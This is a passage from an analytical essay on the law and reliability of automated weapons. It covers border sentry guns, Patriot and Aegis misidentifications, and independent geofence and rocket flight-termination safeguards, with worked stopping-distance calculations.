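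Protesters are an even harder case, because many of them approach a fence on purpose and may ignore warnings. Brehm discusses a European Court of Human Rights case about a Greek Cypriot demonstrator who crossed the ceasefire line in Cyprus to climb a flagpole. A target profile consisting of a human shape would match him, an armed infiltrator and everyone else in the crowd. Less lethal ammunition does less harm to each person but may harm more people. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) describes turrets overlooking the Al Arub refugee camp. The turrets were fixed in place, but their gas reached people in their homes. Residents said that the turrets had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas, and a shopkeeper said that people had learned to keep their doors and windows shut.

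### The human rights objection

Brehm's central argument is about which law applies. The law of armed conflict lets an army attack enemy soldiers because they are soldiers, whatever they are doing at the time. Human rights law doesn't allow anyone to be attacked on the basis of status alone. Outside hostilities, a state may use lethal force only when absolutely necessary, and the person using it must reasonably believe that the individual targeted poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury. This holds even if the individual will otherwise escape.

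Brehm argues that a sentry gun cannot bring the law of armed conflict into force by shooting, because a war requires human beings who intend to wage one. If the gun kills someone on a peaceful border, human rights law governs the killing. Even during a war, the looser rules of armed conflict apply only to force that people direct at the enemy as part of the fighting, so shooting a smuggler from a guard tower is still police work. She doubts that a border between two states formally at war, such as the Koreas, automatically counts as a battlefield.

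Courts have dealt with zones of this kind before. Under the border regime that East Germany ran from 1961 to 1989, many people died trying to leave. Some were shot by guards, and others set off mines, including tripwire fragmentation mines on the fence that the public took for automatic guns. The former head of East Germany's border troops later defended the system, saying that the mined areas were military exclusion zones with warning signs and high fences, and that everyone who tried to cross knew the danger. Former political leaders made similar arguments to the European Court of Human Rights and lost. The court held that preventing people from leaving the country could not justify killing them. It objected to the automatic and indiscriminate effect of the devices, and to the guards' orders to "annihilate" border violators and protect the border at all costs.

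In another case, which came closer to a military purpose, a boy named Erkan Erol lost a leg when he followed his sheep into a minefield that Turkish forces had laid around one of their posts. The court accepted that the mines were meant to protect soldiers, so it did not rule out every such zone. But it found the fence, signs and warnings to villagers "clearly insufficient", especially on grazing land. Brehm concludes that when a weapon will attack anyone who enters, the state must effectively keep out everyone it may not lawfully kill. A state using a sentry gun that treats every human shape as a target would therefore have to keep out almost everybody.

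Brehm thinks that even a gun able to distinguish an infiltrator from a shepherd would not solve the problem, because the infiltrator also has a right to life. In cases from the Cyprus buffer zone, the European court held that the authorities had to judge whether lethal force was necessary against the particular person, even if that person had disobeyed a warning, appeared to be carrying a weapon or wore an enemy uniform. A programmer who decides in advance which types of people to shoot cannot make that judgement about each person.

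She adds a point that also counts against remote-controlled guns. A border guard may shoot to save his own life. If the army replaces him with a machine, the intruder no longer threatens a guard, and one of the main justifications for killing disappears, though there may still be other people to protect.

### The military reply

Armies can answer that they control these zones far more carefully than the objection implies. They can evacuate and mark the ground, warn anyone who enters, and require an operator to approve each shot. According to SIPRI, some lawyers would accept even an unsupervised gun where it is reasonable to assume that no civilians are present and the force would be proportionate in the circumstances. The DMZ is their usual example. Velez-Green agrees that the border between the United States and Mexico would not qualify, because the vast majority of people who cross it illegally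 are not military threats.

Evacuation helps a great deal because it brings r close to zero. It works best when the army also controls the approaches and has a military reason for closing the ground. The East German zone shows that signs and fences do not make a zone lawful when its purpose is to stop civilians from leaving. The farmland in Gaza was unmarked, so it did not meet even the basic condition that people know where the zone begins.

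Warnings are useful mainly when someone watches how people respond. An operator can see that a man has stopped and looks confused, or that he has turned round to help someone who has fallen. Human authorisation is the most convincing part of the reply because it allows a decision about the individual, and the long approach to a sentry gun usually leaves time to make one. But the operator must be free to decide. An operator ordered to shoot anyone in the zone applies much the same target profile as an automatic gun, though more slowly. The European court made essentially this complaint about East Germany's human guards.

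Velez-Green wants to give up some of that control. South Korea's defences stretch about 250 kilometres, and Seoul is only 35 miles from the border. He fears that waves of attackers, or several incursions at once, would overwhelm operators who had to approve every engagement, and that a sniper might escape while they gave permission. A gun under human supervision could fire immediately, which he thinks would make a North Korean attack less likely to succeed and so less likely to happen. If the gun chose a wrong target, an operator could disable it by a remote signal or a switch on the machine, though he admits that this would probably come too late for the first victims.

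His case is strong for an invasion but weak for an ordinary night. During an invasion, almost everyone crossing the zone would be a soldier, the law of armed conflict would apply, and delay could lead to many deaths. On an ordinary night, one person on foot may well be a defector, and waiting ten minutes would do little harm. The legal rules for firing the gun could therefore change from one day to the next, but its heat and motion sensors cannot detect that a war has begun or ended. Brehm concludes that people must stay involved enough to notice when the applicable law changes and adjust the gun in time.

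### How the Gaza towers failed on 7 October 2023

Israel had built its towers for emergencies like the attack that Hamas led from Gaza on 7 October 2023. According to Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says*, which draws on a report by Israeli Army Radio, Hamas easily disabled the guns on top of the towers with drones early in the assault, and fighters then crossed into Israel.

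The guns failed to defend the border. This differs from the three earlier kinds of failure, because the guns did not leave their posts, shoot the wrong people or take on a new task. Their fixed mount made them safer for people out of range, but it also made them easier to attack, because an enemy has plenty of time to study a tower that stays in one place for years. StrategyPage estimated that 16 or 17 towers could cover the whole border with Gaza. A gun with a range of 2,000 metres covers up to four kilometres of fence, so losing one tower could open a gap of several kilometres.

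An automatic mode would probably not have saved the towers. It can keep a gun firing when the link to its operators fails or when they have too many targets, but not after a drone has knocked the gun out. Remote control adds points of failure, since the cameras, the link, the command centre and the gun must all work. If an army moves soldiers away from the border because it has these guns, fewer people are nearby when part of the system fails.

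Israel has since added to its equipment. The Jerusalem Post reported in 2026 that Israel was using a new artificial intelligence system to detect and track people and objects along its borders. The system does not shoot. Another 2026 report in the newspaper describes the SMASH Hopper, a remote-controlled gun for border security and other tasks that can also fire at small drones. The gun might reduce the weakness that Hamas exploited if it can hit several drones arriving together.

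The army also planned to use the old system in the occupied West Bank. WAFA (2024), the Palestinian news agency, dates the Army Radio report to 15 December 2024 and says the towers would be the first of their kind there. The army would install dozens of them at checkpoints, settlement entrances and other control points, and production had already begun. The army could tell people to stay away from the Gaza fence, but people have to approach a checkpoint to get through it, so being within range does not indicate whether they are hostile.

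## Air defence systems limited by type of target

Limiting a machine by type of target should work better in the air than on the ground. A farmer walking towards a fence looks much like a soldier to a heat sensor, but a missile differs far more from an airliner because it is smaller, often faster, and flies straight at its target. Armed forces rely widely on this limit. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites an estimate that at least 89 of them operate air defence systems. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft after classifying both as missiles.

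### How the systems tell missiles from aircraft

Patriot fires missiles from mobile launchers at aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. Aegis does a similar job on warships, and Phalanx guns fire at targets that get past it.

Bode and Watts describe how an air defence system usually engages a target. A radar detects an object, and a computer tracks it and calculates its speed and course. The computer then compares the track with the zones in which the system may fire. These zones are drawn to take account of the known flight paths of airliners and friendly military aircraft. If several threats approach at once, the computer ranks them by rules that programmers wrote in advance. A launcher then fires, on an operator's command or automatically.

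The target profile mostly describes how a target moves. Patriot's profile includes speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The crew sees the computer's conclusion as an icon on a screen, MIT Technology Review explains.

The system can also send a coded radio signal, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply is weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder, like a missile, does not reply. Patriot nevertheless counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile.

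Operators also choose a mode. Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires human authorisation, while its automatic mode leaves only human supervision.

### Why an automatic mode exists

A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. At 900 metres a second, it arrives in under 17. If ten of the slower missiles appeared at once and a crew needed five seconds to approve each shot, the approvals would take all 50 seconds.

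In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks the mode suited Safeguard because a country under nuclear attack will accept a high risk of error. Patriot engages targets much lower, among other aircraft, where mistakes are more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

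That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the interceptions were too fast for people to manage by hand. Hawley writes that the Army was too pleased with Patriot after the war and began to trust the mode without good reason, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

Automatic fire is safer over open sea or under an empty sky because r, the rate at which the wrong people come within reach, is low. Few things fly towards a warship in mid-ocean at hundreds of metres a second, and most of those are missiles. Borsari of CEPA also cites uncluttered surroundings as one reason such systems behave predictably. The need for speed helps explain why US policy exempts some automatic defences of fixed sites from its special review of autonomous weapons.

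### How a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado

In 2003, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, it had no assigned role against aircraft, so friendly aircraft were officially outside its target profile.

Early on 23 March, local time, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the second jet began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter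 and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The battery then sent an IFF signal and got no reply, because two separate checks had failed. The Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew launched the missile themselves, and the inquiry calls the battery's operation "autonomous" only in the sense that it was working alone.

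The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them, with no sign that it was friendly, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The Register (2004) names the two men who died as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about a minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The Cove gives three minutes from classification to destruction, which would include the missile's flight. A well-trained crew might use a minute to question the symbol, but could do little in ten seconds except accept or reject it. The British board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed the crew if the missile had been real.

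*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied but criticised the rules as not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. Its recommendations included research into how the Tornado's IFF system could fail and closer coordination of airspace. The commander who reviewed them added an IFF check by radio after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

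### How an order to get ready became an order to fire

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, so the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This simple safeguard did not depend on the computer classifying targets correctly.

Radar interference then produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare for a possible launch, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The order therefore removed the only barrier to firing, and the first available launcher fired.

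The ballistic missile that the interceptor was meant to hit did not exist. When the interceptor's own seeker switched on near the expected target, it found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, and The Register reports that he died instantly.

The standby setting worked as long as the launchers stayed in it. It failed because the same order meant "prepare" in one mode and "fire" in another, and the director either did not know or did not remember which mode the batteries were in. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley regards this as hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

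The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's use, then barred it from firing, even in self-defence, without specific Air Force approval for each launch. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, though by luck no more missiles came.

### Rare errors in a crowded sky

The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units during the campaign. If every unit had observed every flight, there would have been 2.46 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and the two mistakes would be a rate of less than one in a million. The bound on wrongful engagements combined a very small q with a very large r × T.

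The record looks much worse when measured by shots fired. Of the eleven engagements by US Patriot units, nine were against real missiles and two, or 18 per cent, were against friends. Both figures are correct, because a classifier that almost never errs can still produce a large share of wrong shots when friends outnumber enemies by more than 4,000 to one.

At the same ratio of friendly flights to missiles, silence on IFF is weak evidence that a track is hostile. If transponders failed on 1 per cent of the 41,000 flights, to take an invented figure, there would be 410 silent friendly flights and nine silent missiles, so only about one silent track in 47 would be hostile. The system would have to use flight profiles to tell them apart. If one in a hundred of the silent friendly flights matched the profile of a missile at some point, there would be about four false alarms. A tighter profile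 that matched one in a thousand would cut that to 0.4. But too tight a profile might exclude an unfamiliar enemy missile, which is presumably why the programmers made Patriot's criteria so broad.

The real failure rate of Mode 4 is not public, but the Defense Science Board says it performed "very poorly". Training exercises had shown the same weakness, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it. The Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, connecting the separate air defence systems better and giving operators more control.

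### Iran Air 655 and a crew that misread the data

People can also make fatal mistakes when the machine's data are correct. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, which carried Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had recorded an airliner climbing along a civil air route and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, and the captain authorised the launch.

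Telling operators to distrust their computers would therefore not be enough. The Patriot crew needed to question their system's classification, while the Vincennes crew needed to recheck what theirs had recorded. A Mode 1 reply over Kuwait and the airliner's rising altitude over the Gulf could each have corrected the crew's first impression, but someone needed the time and training to look for them.

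### When approval becomes a formality

Hawley reports that Army tests before the war had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully correct the fault in the software, and crews were not taught about it in training. Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system without question. They practised fixed drills, and the Army often gave key posts to inexperienced people. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), crews had also lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the sky after twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles.

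The result was automation bias, which is especially hard to resist after a long quiet watch. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He says officials often treated the formal requirement for "positive human control" as met if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

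Bode and Watts argue that this problem extends well beyond Patriot. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least sixty states have used, and recorded what each could do automatically, how fast it reacted and how many targets it could handle at once. They also studied four sets of incidents: the Patriot shootdowns, Iran Air 655, and the shootdowns of a Malaysian airliner by a Buk missile in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner by a Tor system in 2020. They conclude that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, with remaining tasks that are "minimal but impossibly complex". They argue that even when operators must approve each target, the speed of the system can leave them only a brief chance to refuse.

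The evidence for that conclusion is uneven. The catalogue draws on makers' advertising, government statements, think-tank reports and the press, and Bode and Watts warn that they could not check exactly what the systems can do. Sources also use "autonomous" in different senses, as in the British inquiry's report on the Tornado. A system's reaction time does not show how long its crew spends on a decision. All four sets of incidents are failures, so they can show how human control breaks down but not how often. The Patriot record is the stronger evidence because investigators had access to the crews, and it supports the central claim that human approval can add very little.

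Bode and Watts quote an opposing view from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. The campaign thought that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control because they work within tight parameters, target munitions rather than people, and let a person override them. This is a reasonable description of the systems' rules, but under its own rules Patriot was also meant to target missiles, and both aircraft it shot down had people aboard.

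### Lives saved and changes made

The argument for automatic air defence is that it stops missiles. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. Nobody knows how many people the missiles would otherwise have killed, but one hit on a crowded base could have killed far more than the three airmen who died. People would still make mistakes without automation. The Board describes a third incident, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

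Hawley considers automatic mode necessary against a mass attack, when a crew that insisted on approving everything would be overwhelmed. But he objects that Patriot's automatic mode was nearly all or nothing and left operators few points at which to influence it.

The Army rewrote the software and added a coordination centre to the battalion command post, so that two people in a van would no longer have to make firing decisions alone. Trainees learned to question the system's classifications and practised on situations like those of 2003. But Hawley reported in 2007 that friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent" when the Army tested the new software in 2006. A decade later he wrote that they still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Training had not become much longer, and soldiers still changed jobs before they had mastered this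 one.

### Misidentifications since 2024

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The partisan site Conservative Free Press, drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports in *Navy's Shocking Mistake* that the ship's crew mistook jets returning from strikes on Yemen for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of that country. Both people in the jet ejected and survived, and another missile narrowly missed a second jet. The ship's IFF equipment was working badly. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also reports that the Navy blamed rushed training and failed equipment.

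The Tornado, the F/A-18 over Iraq and the jets near the Gettysburg were all on their way home. An aircraft returning to base flies towards the place that the air defences are guarding, as an attacking missile does. This can happen even over an otherwise empty ocean, when a carrier's own jets come back to land. With the safe corridors that the Defense Science Board proposed, crews would know where to expect friendly aircraft.

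But an enemy can also follow a friendly aircraft's route. In January 2024 a drone killed American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. According to preliminary reports cited in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024), the defenders may have mistaken it for a returning American drone. Making crews more reluctant to fire would reduce deaths from friendly fire but might increase deaths from enemy attacks.

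In March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait while Iran was firing missiles and drones at Gulf states. NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives* reports that US Central Command called it an apparent friendly-fire incident and that all six crew members ejected safely. NDTV assumes that ground-based defences were responsible, but Central Command's statement did not identify the weapon. The case is therefore better evidence of the danger of flying among nervous allies than of any fault in automatic targeting.

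Small drones make it harder to sort targets by type, because they can fly at about the speed of a light aircraft. They also bring air defence into civilian airspace, as with the American counter-drone lasers on the Mexican border. Dagens' *Putin’s troops kill Russian influencer after mistaking his plane for Ukrainian drone* reports that Russian air defences shot down a light aircraft near Moscow and killed both people on board. The authorities had not confirmed this. A fellow aviator said the pilot had filed a flight plan and had his transponder on.

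In Denmark, soldiers fired 43 shots at a supposed drone over the Borris training area on 28 September 2025. They first said they had fired at an object 150 to 200 metres up, about ten minutes after a passenger plane had passed at 2,800 metres. Witnesses disputed the timing, and Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri* reports that the army no longer rules out that the soldiers fired as the plane passed. sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) reports that the broadcaster TV2 found a message that also contradicts the original timeline. No automatic system is known to have been involved. If the soldiers did fire at the airliner, a radar with an altitude limit could have prevented the mistake, since the plane was at least fourteen times as high as the drone they described.

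## Independent mechanisms that stop a machine at a boundary

An altitude limit, like the one that might have kept the Danish soldiers from firing at an airliner, depends on a single number, which a machine can check far more reliably than it can tell a missile from an aircraft. Position limits work similarly. A guard mechanism can compare a machine's position with its permitted area and stop it before it crosses the boundary. An independent guard has its own sensors, power and logic, so a fault in the machine's main controller does not disable the guard.

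Two civil systems show how these independent mechanisms work. NASA developed Safeguard, a small box that keeps a drone inside a set area. Flight termination systems destroy rockets that stray off course.

### How Safeguard decides when to stop a drone

Many commercial drones already have a geofence. *SAFEGUARD* (Young, Dill and colleagues) describes two weaknesses in the usual design. The geofence typically runs on the same processor and operating system as the autopilot, so whatever crashes one can crash the other. Most geofences also rely on satellite navigation alone, and a low-flying drone can lose the signal behind buildings.

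The Safeguard box runs separately from the autopilot and needs nothing from it or from a radio link during the flight. Before take-off, the operator loads the corners of one area that the drone must stay inside and of any areas it must stay out of. The box then repeats five steps until the drone lands.

1. It estimates the drone's position and speed from its own receivers.
2. It predicts how far the drone would travel if its motors stopped at that moment.
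3. It compares that distance with the distance to the boundary.
4. If the margin is getting thin, it warns the autopilot or the pilot, who can still slow down or turn away.
5. If the drone keeps going until it has only just enough room left, it triggers a separate mechanism, which might cut the motors or open a parachute.

Young and colleagues call the predicted distance ε. The motors stop when the drone comes within ε of the boundary. The warning comes earlier, at ρ times ε, where ρ is a number above 1 that the operator can adjust. If ε is 15 metres and ρ is 2, the warning comes 30 metres from the boundary and the motors stop at 15 metres. Both distances grow as the drone speeds up, because a faster drone travels farther while it falls.

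Safeguard uses two different calculations to decide whether the drone is inside the boundary. One draws an imaginary line outwards from the drone and counts how often it crosses the boundary, since an odd number means that the drone is inside. The other counts how many times the boundary winds around the drone. Such calculations can go wrong with awkward shapes, for instance when the line runs exactly through a corner. The team therefore checked the software with mathematical proof, which exposed problem cases that they could then fix. They also wrote the software to NASA's standard for important uncrewed spacecraft. These steps don't protect against an operator typing in the wrong coordinates, so the team also adopted the checks that airliners' navigation data must pass.

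A guard needs separate sensors because two systems that share a sensor also share its errors. If an autopilot placed the drone 100 metres west of its true position, a geofence using the same estimate would have the same error, and the drone could cross the line without triggering an alarm. The guard also needs its own power, so that an electrical fault that freezes the controls does not disable the guard too, and its own way of stopping the machine. Safeguard sends its warning to the autopilot, but a failed autopilot may not respond, so the signal to cut the motors takes a different route.

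### Test flights and two real power cuts

Young and colleagues first flew Safeguard without connecting it to anything else on the drone. The drone repeatedly crossed the edge of a rectangle at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia, and they found no false alarms or missed detections over a series of these flights. In another test, the drone flew along a street at 8 metres a second towards a junction it had to stay out of. Safeguard's warnings made it turn back three times. The team then simulated a failed autopilot that ignored the warning, and Safeguard forced the drone to land before it reached the junction.

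A forced landing saves the drone but does not test what happens when the power is cut. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes how a NASA team tested a real power cut while preparing a competition for small companies. Competitors' drones were to search a square 50 metres across inside a stadium, with the boundary about 27 metres from the square at its closest point. The team connected Safeguard to a small explosive cutter that severs the wire between the battery and the motors. To build up to this, they flew six flights in which the signal only lit a lamp and two more in which it cut a spare wire.

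They then armed the cutter on a Tarot X6 drone, which was supposed to search the square and deliberately fly at the boundary. But when the operator handed control to the autopilot, the drone surged upwards, began an emergency landing without holding its position, and drifted towards the boundary in an 8-knot wind. The safety pilot was still trying to regain control when Safeguard cut the motors. The drone fell from 39 metres and landed about 18 metres farther on, inside the boundary by the team's estimate. This accident is stronger evidence than a planned test because the fault was not staged.

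The other power cut went as planned. A DJI S1000 flew towards the boundary at about 5 metres a second, lost power, and travelled 15 metres in the three seconds it took to fall. According to NASA, it landed in a net that the researchers had put up to protect it.

Both drones travelled farther than a simple falling-object calculation predicted, the Tarot by 6 metres and the S1000 by 3. The team attributed most of the difference to wind and to lift from propellers that were still spinning. For the competition they added a buffer of 10 metres, enough for a 15-knot wind. Without wind, a drone flying at 5 metres a second would travel 12.4 metres horizontally while falling from a height of 30 metres. With the buffer, the team allowed for 22.4 metres, 0.1 metres less than the worst case in their simulations.

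Geuther and colleagues also report that moving the antennas from a tray under the drone to its upper deck reduced the position error by "approximately 500%". An error cannot fall by more than 100%, so this probably means that the old error was five or six times the new one. An independent guard with correct software can therefore still perform badly if its hardware is mounted in the wrong place.

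The team flew 48 times, for four hours in total. That is a good start for a safety device but far too little to establish a very low failure rate. Even if every flight had been a fair test of the device and none had failed, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 6 per cent. The drones were also slow, NASA's own engineers ran the tests, and no enemy was trying to defeat the device.

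An armed drone would need more than a guard that cuts its motors. Cutting the motors keeps the aircraft inside the boundary but drops a live munition on anyone underneath. The guard would also have to control the weapon's release and allow for how far the weapon travels afterwards. If a bomb can glide 300 metres, the guard has to block its release anywhere within 300 metres of the boundary.

### Rockets that destroy themselves

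A rocket's flight termination system follows the same loop but ends it with explosives. The charges tear open the tanks, so the rocket breaks up over an empty area instead of flying on towards a town. The journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan explains in Aerospace America that a person on the ground often decides whether to fire them, and typically takes three to five seconds. An onboard computer takes milliseconds and can keep tracking the rocket after it has passed over the horizon. In 2017, for the first time, a Falcon 9 took off from Cape Canaveral without a person standing by to trigger the charges.

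These computers need an independent source of data on the rocket's position. A system that the company ATK tested in November 2013 used tracking data separate from the rocket's own instruments, according to SpaceNews. Tech Briefs describes a design that combines satellite positioning with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The design checks each source against the other and keeps working if one sensor or computer fails.

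Designers who duplicate a guard must choose how the copies vote. Suppose that each of two computers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly ordering a rocket's destruction and the same chance of missing a real emergency, and that they fail independently. If either computer can destroy the rocket alone, the chance of missing an emergency falls to one in a million, but the chance of needless destruction rises to about 1 in 500. If both must agree, the chance of needless destruction falls to one in a million, but the chance of missing an emergency rises to about 1 in 500. The version of Safeguard that Geuther and colleagues tested favours stopping, because it cuts the power if either of its two satellite-positioning sources fails or if the two disagree too much.

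A correct decision to destroy a rocket can still fail if the explosives are too weak. On the first full test flight of Starship, in April 2023, the rocket strayed from its course and began to tumble. According to SpaceX's account, reproduced by SatNews (2023), the onboard system ordered the rocket's destruction and all the detonators fired. But the rocket stayed in one piece for about another 40 seconds, and broke up almost four minutes after its engines had ignited. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that the charges took far too long to rupture the tanks and that thicker air lower down had probably helped to pull the rocket apart.

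The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico, but a rocket that turned towards the coast soon after launch could have reached people in that time. At 500 metres a second, it would cover 20 kilometres in 40 seconds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, required SpaceX to complete 63 corrective actions, some of them for the termination system.

SpaceX fitted larger charges. OPB's *A ‘successful failure’* (2023) reports that on the second flight, in November 2023, mission control lost contact with the upper stage near the end of its burn, and the company said the automatic system had triggered. According to Fortune (2023), SpaceX officials thought the system had blown up the stage over the Gulf. The stage had reached space by then, so thick air could not have broken it up in place of the charges. One success is still weak evidence that the problem is fixed,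 especially as the charges had to break up only one stage instead of the whole rocket.

People have made mistakes with these systems too. In 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket veered off course just after launch and crashed near a village. The government reported six deaths, while independent reports suggest hundreds. Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, told O'Callaghan that the rocket carried a termination system but that China had decided not to use it, for fear of damaging valuable buildings near the launch site. An automatic system would have followed a rule written before the launch, when its designers had more time to weigh the danger to a village against damage to buildings. In 2017 a safety officer destroyed a healthy Rocket Lab rocket 224 kilometres up because a programming error in ground equipment had cut off its data link, which an automatic system on board would not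 have needed.

### How much room a drone needs to stop

A drone that can hover can brake, so its guard can stop it without making it fall. The distance from the boundary at which the guard must act depends on the largest error in the estimated position (e), the speed towards the boundary (v), the delay before braking begins (t), and the rate of braking (a).

The drone may be e metres closer to the boundary than it appears. It covers vt metres before the brakes take hold. Braking from v to a standstill takes v/a seconds, and the average speed over that time is v/2, so the drone covers another v²/(2a) metres. The guard must therefore act at a distance of

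d = e + vt + v²/(2a).

If e is 10 metres, v is 20 metres a second, t is 1 second and a is 4 metres per second squared, then d is 10 + 20 + 50, or 80 metres. The table shows d for different speeds, with the same error, delay and braking, and how much of a field 500 metres square remains for normal flight if the drone may approach any edge at that speed.

| Speed (m/s) | Distance covered during the delay (m) | Braking distance (m) | Total with position error (m) | Share of the field left |
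|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 18 | 86% |
| 10 | 10 | 12.5 | 32.5 | 76% |
| 20 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 46% |
| 30 | 30 | 112.5 | 152.5 | 15% |

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so slowing down near the boundary saves more room than a better receiver. Halving the speed from 20 metres a second to 10 saves 47.5 metres, compared with 5 metres from halving the positioning error from 10 metres to 5. The permitted zone on a border may be long and thin, and a strip less than 160 metres wide would leave no room for a drone flying across it at 20 metres a second.

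A guard should not wait for a person to react, because the delay lengthens the distance the drone needs to stop. At 20 metres a second, a drone needs 80 metres if the guard reacts in one second and 140 metres if an operator takes four. Software also adds delay. Geuther and colleagues give Safeguard's calculation cycle as 0.55 seconds, in which a drone at that speed covers 11 metres.

The formula assumes that the drone can brake. An aeroplane that cannot hover has to turn instead, and if it can accelerate sideways at the same 4 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres to turn parallel to the boundary, twice the braking distance. If the motors have failed or the guard has cut them, the last term becomes the horizontal distance the drone travels as it falls. Ignoring wind and air resistance, this is v√(2h/g) from a height of h metres, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 metres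 a second, the drone travels about 49 metres from a height of 30 metres and about 99 from 120. Designers who want a guard to work with or without the motors have to use the larger of the distances for the two cases.

### Jamming and false signals

Every term in the formula except e, the position error, describes the drone itself. The position error also depends on outside signals, which an enemy can interfere with.

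Satellite-navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. A jammer masks them with noise, so the receiver gives a poor position or none, and the guard can detect the fault. Spoofing, which means sending false signals that imitate the real ones, is more dangerous because the receiver may report a wrong position with no sign of a fault. Suppose a false signal makes a drone appear 200 metres farther inside its area than it is. At a speed of 20 metres a second, the guard acts when the drone appears to be 80 metres from the boundary. By then the drone is 120 metres beyond it, because the guard used the right formula with the wrong value of e.

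A spare satellite receiver gives little protection against a false signal. Comparing two receivers catches a fault in one of them, but a false signal may make both report the same wrong position. The guard needs position sources that fail for different reasons.

Inertial sensors need no outside signal, so nobody can jam them by radio, but their errors build up. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration puts the estimated position 18 metres out after a minute and 1,800 metres out after ten. These sensors are therefore useful for detecting a sudden jump in the position given by satellite navigation, or for getting a drone safely to the ground, but a cheap set cannot guide a long flight by itself. Cameras can match the ground below with stored pictures, although they may fail in darkness, cloud or snow, or over a featureless sea. Young and colleagues tested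 Safeguard with Locata, a network of small ground-based radio transmitters that works independently of GPS. An army could put up such transmitters on its own side of a border, but an enemy could jam or destroy them.

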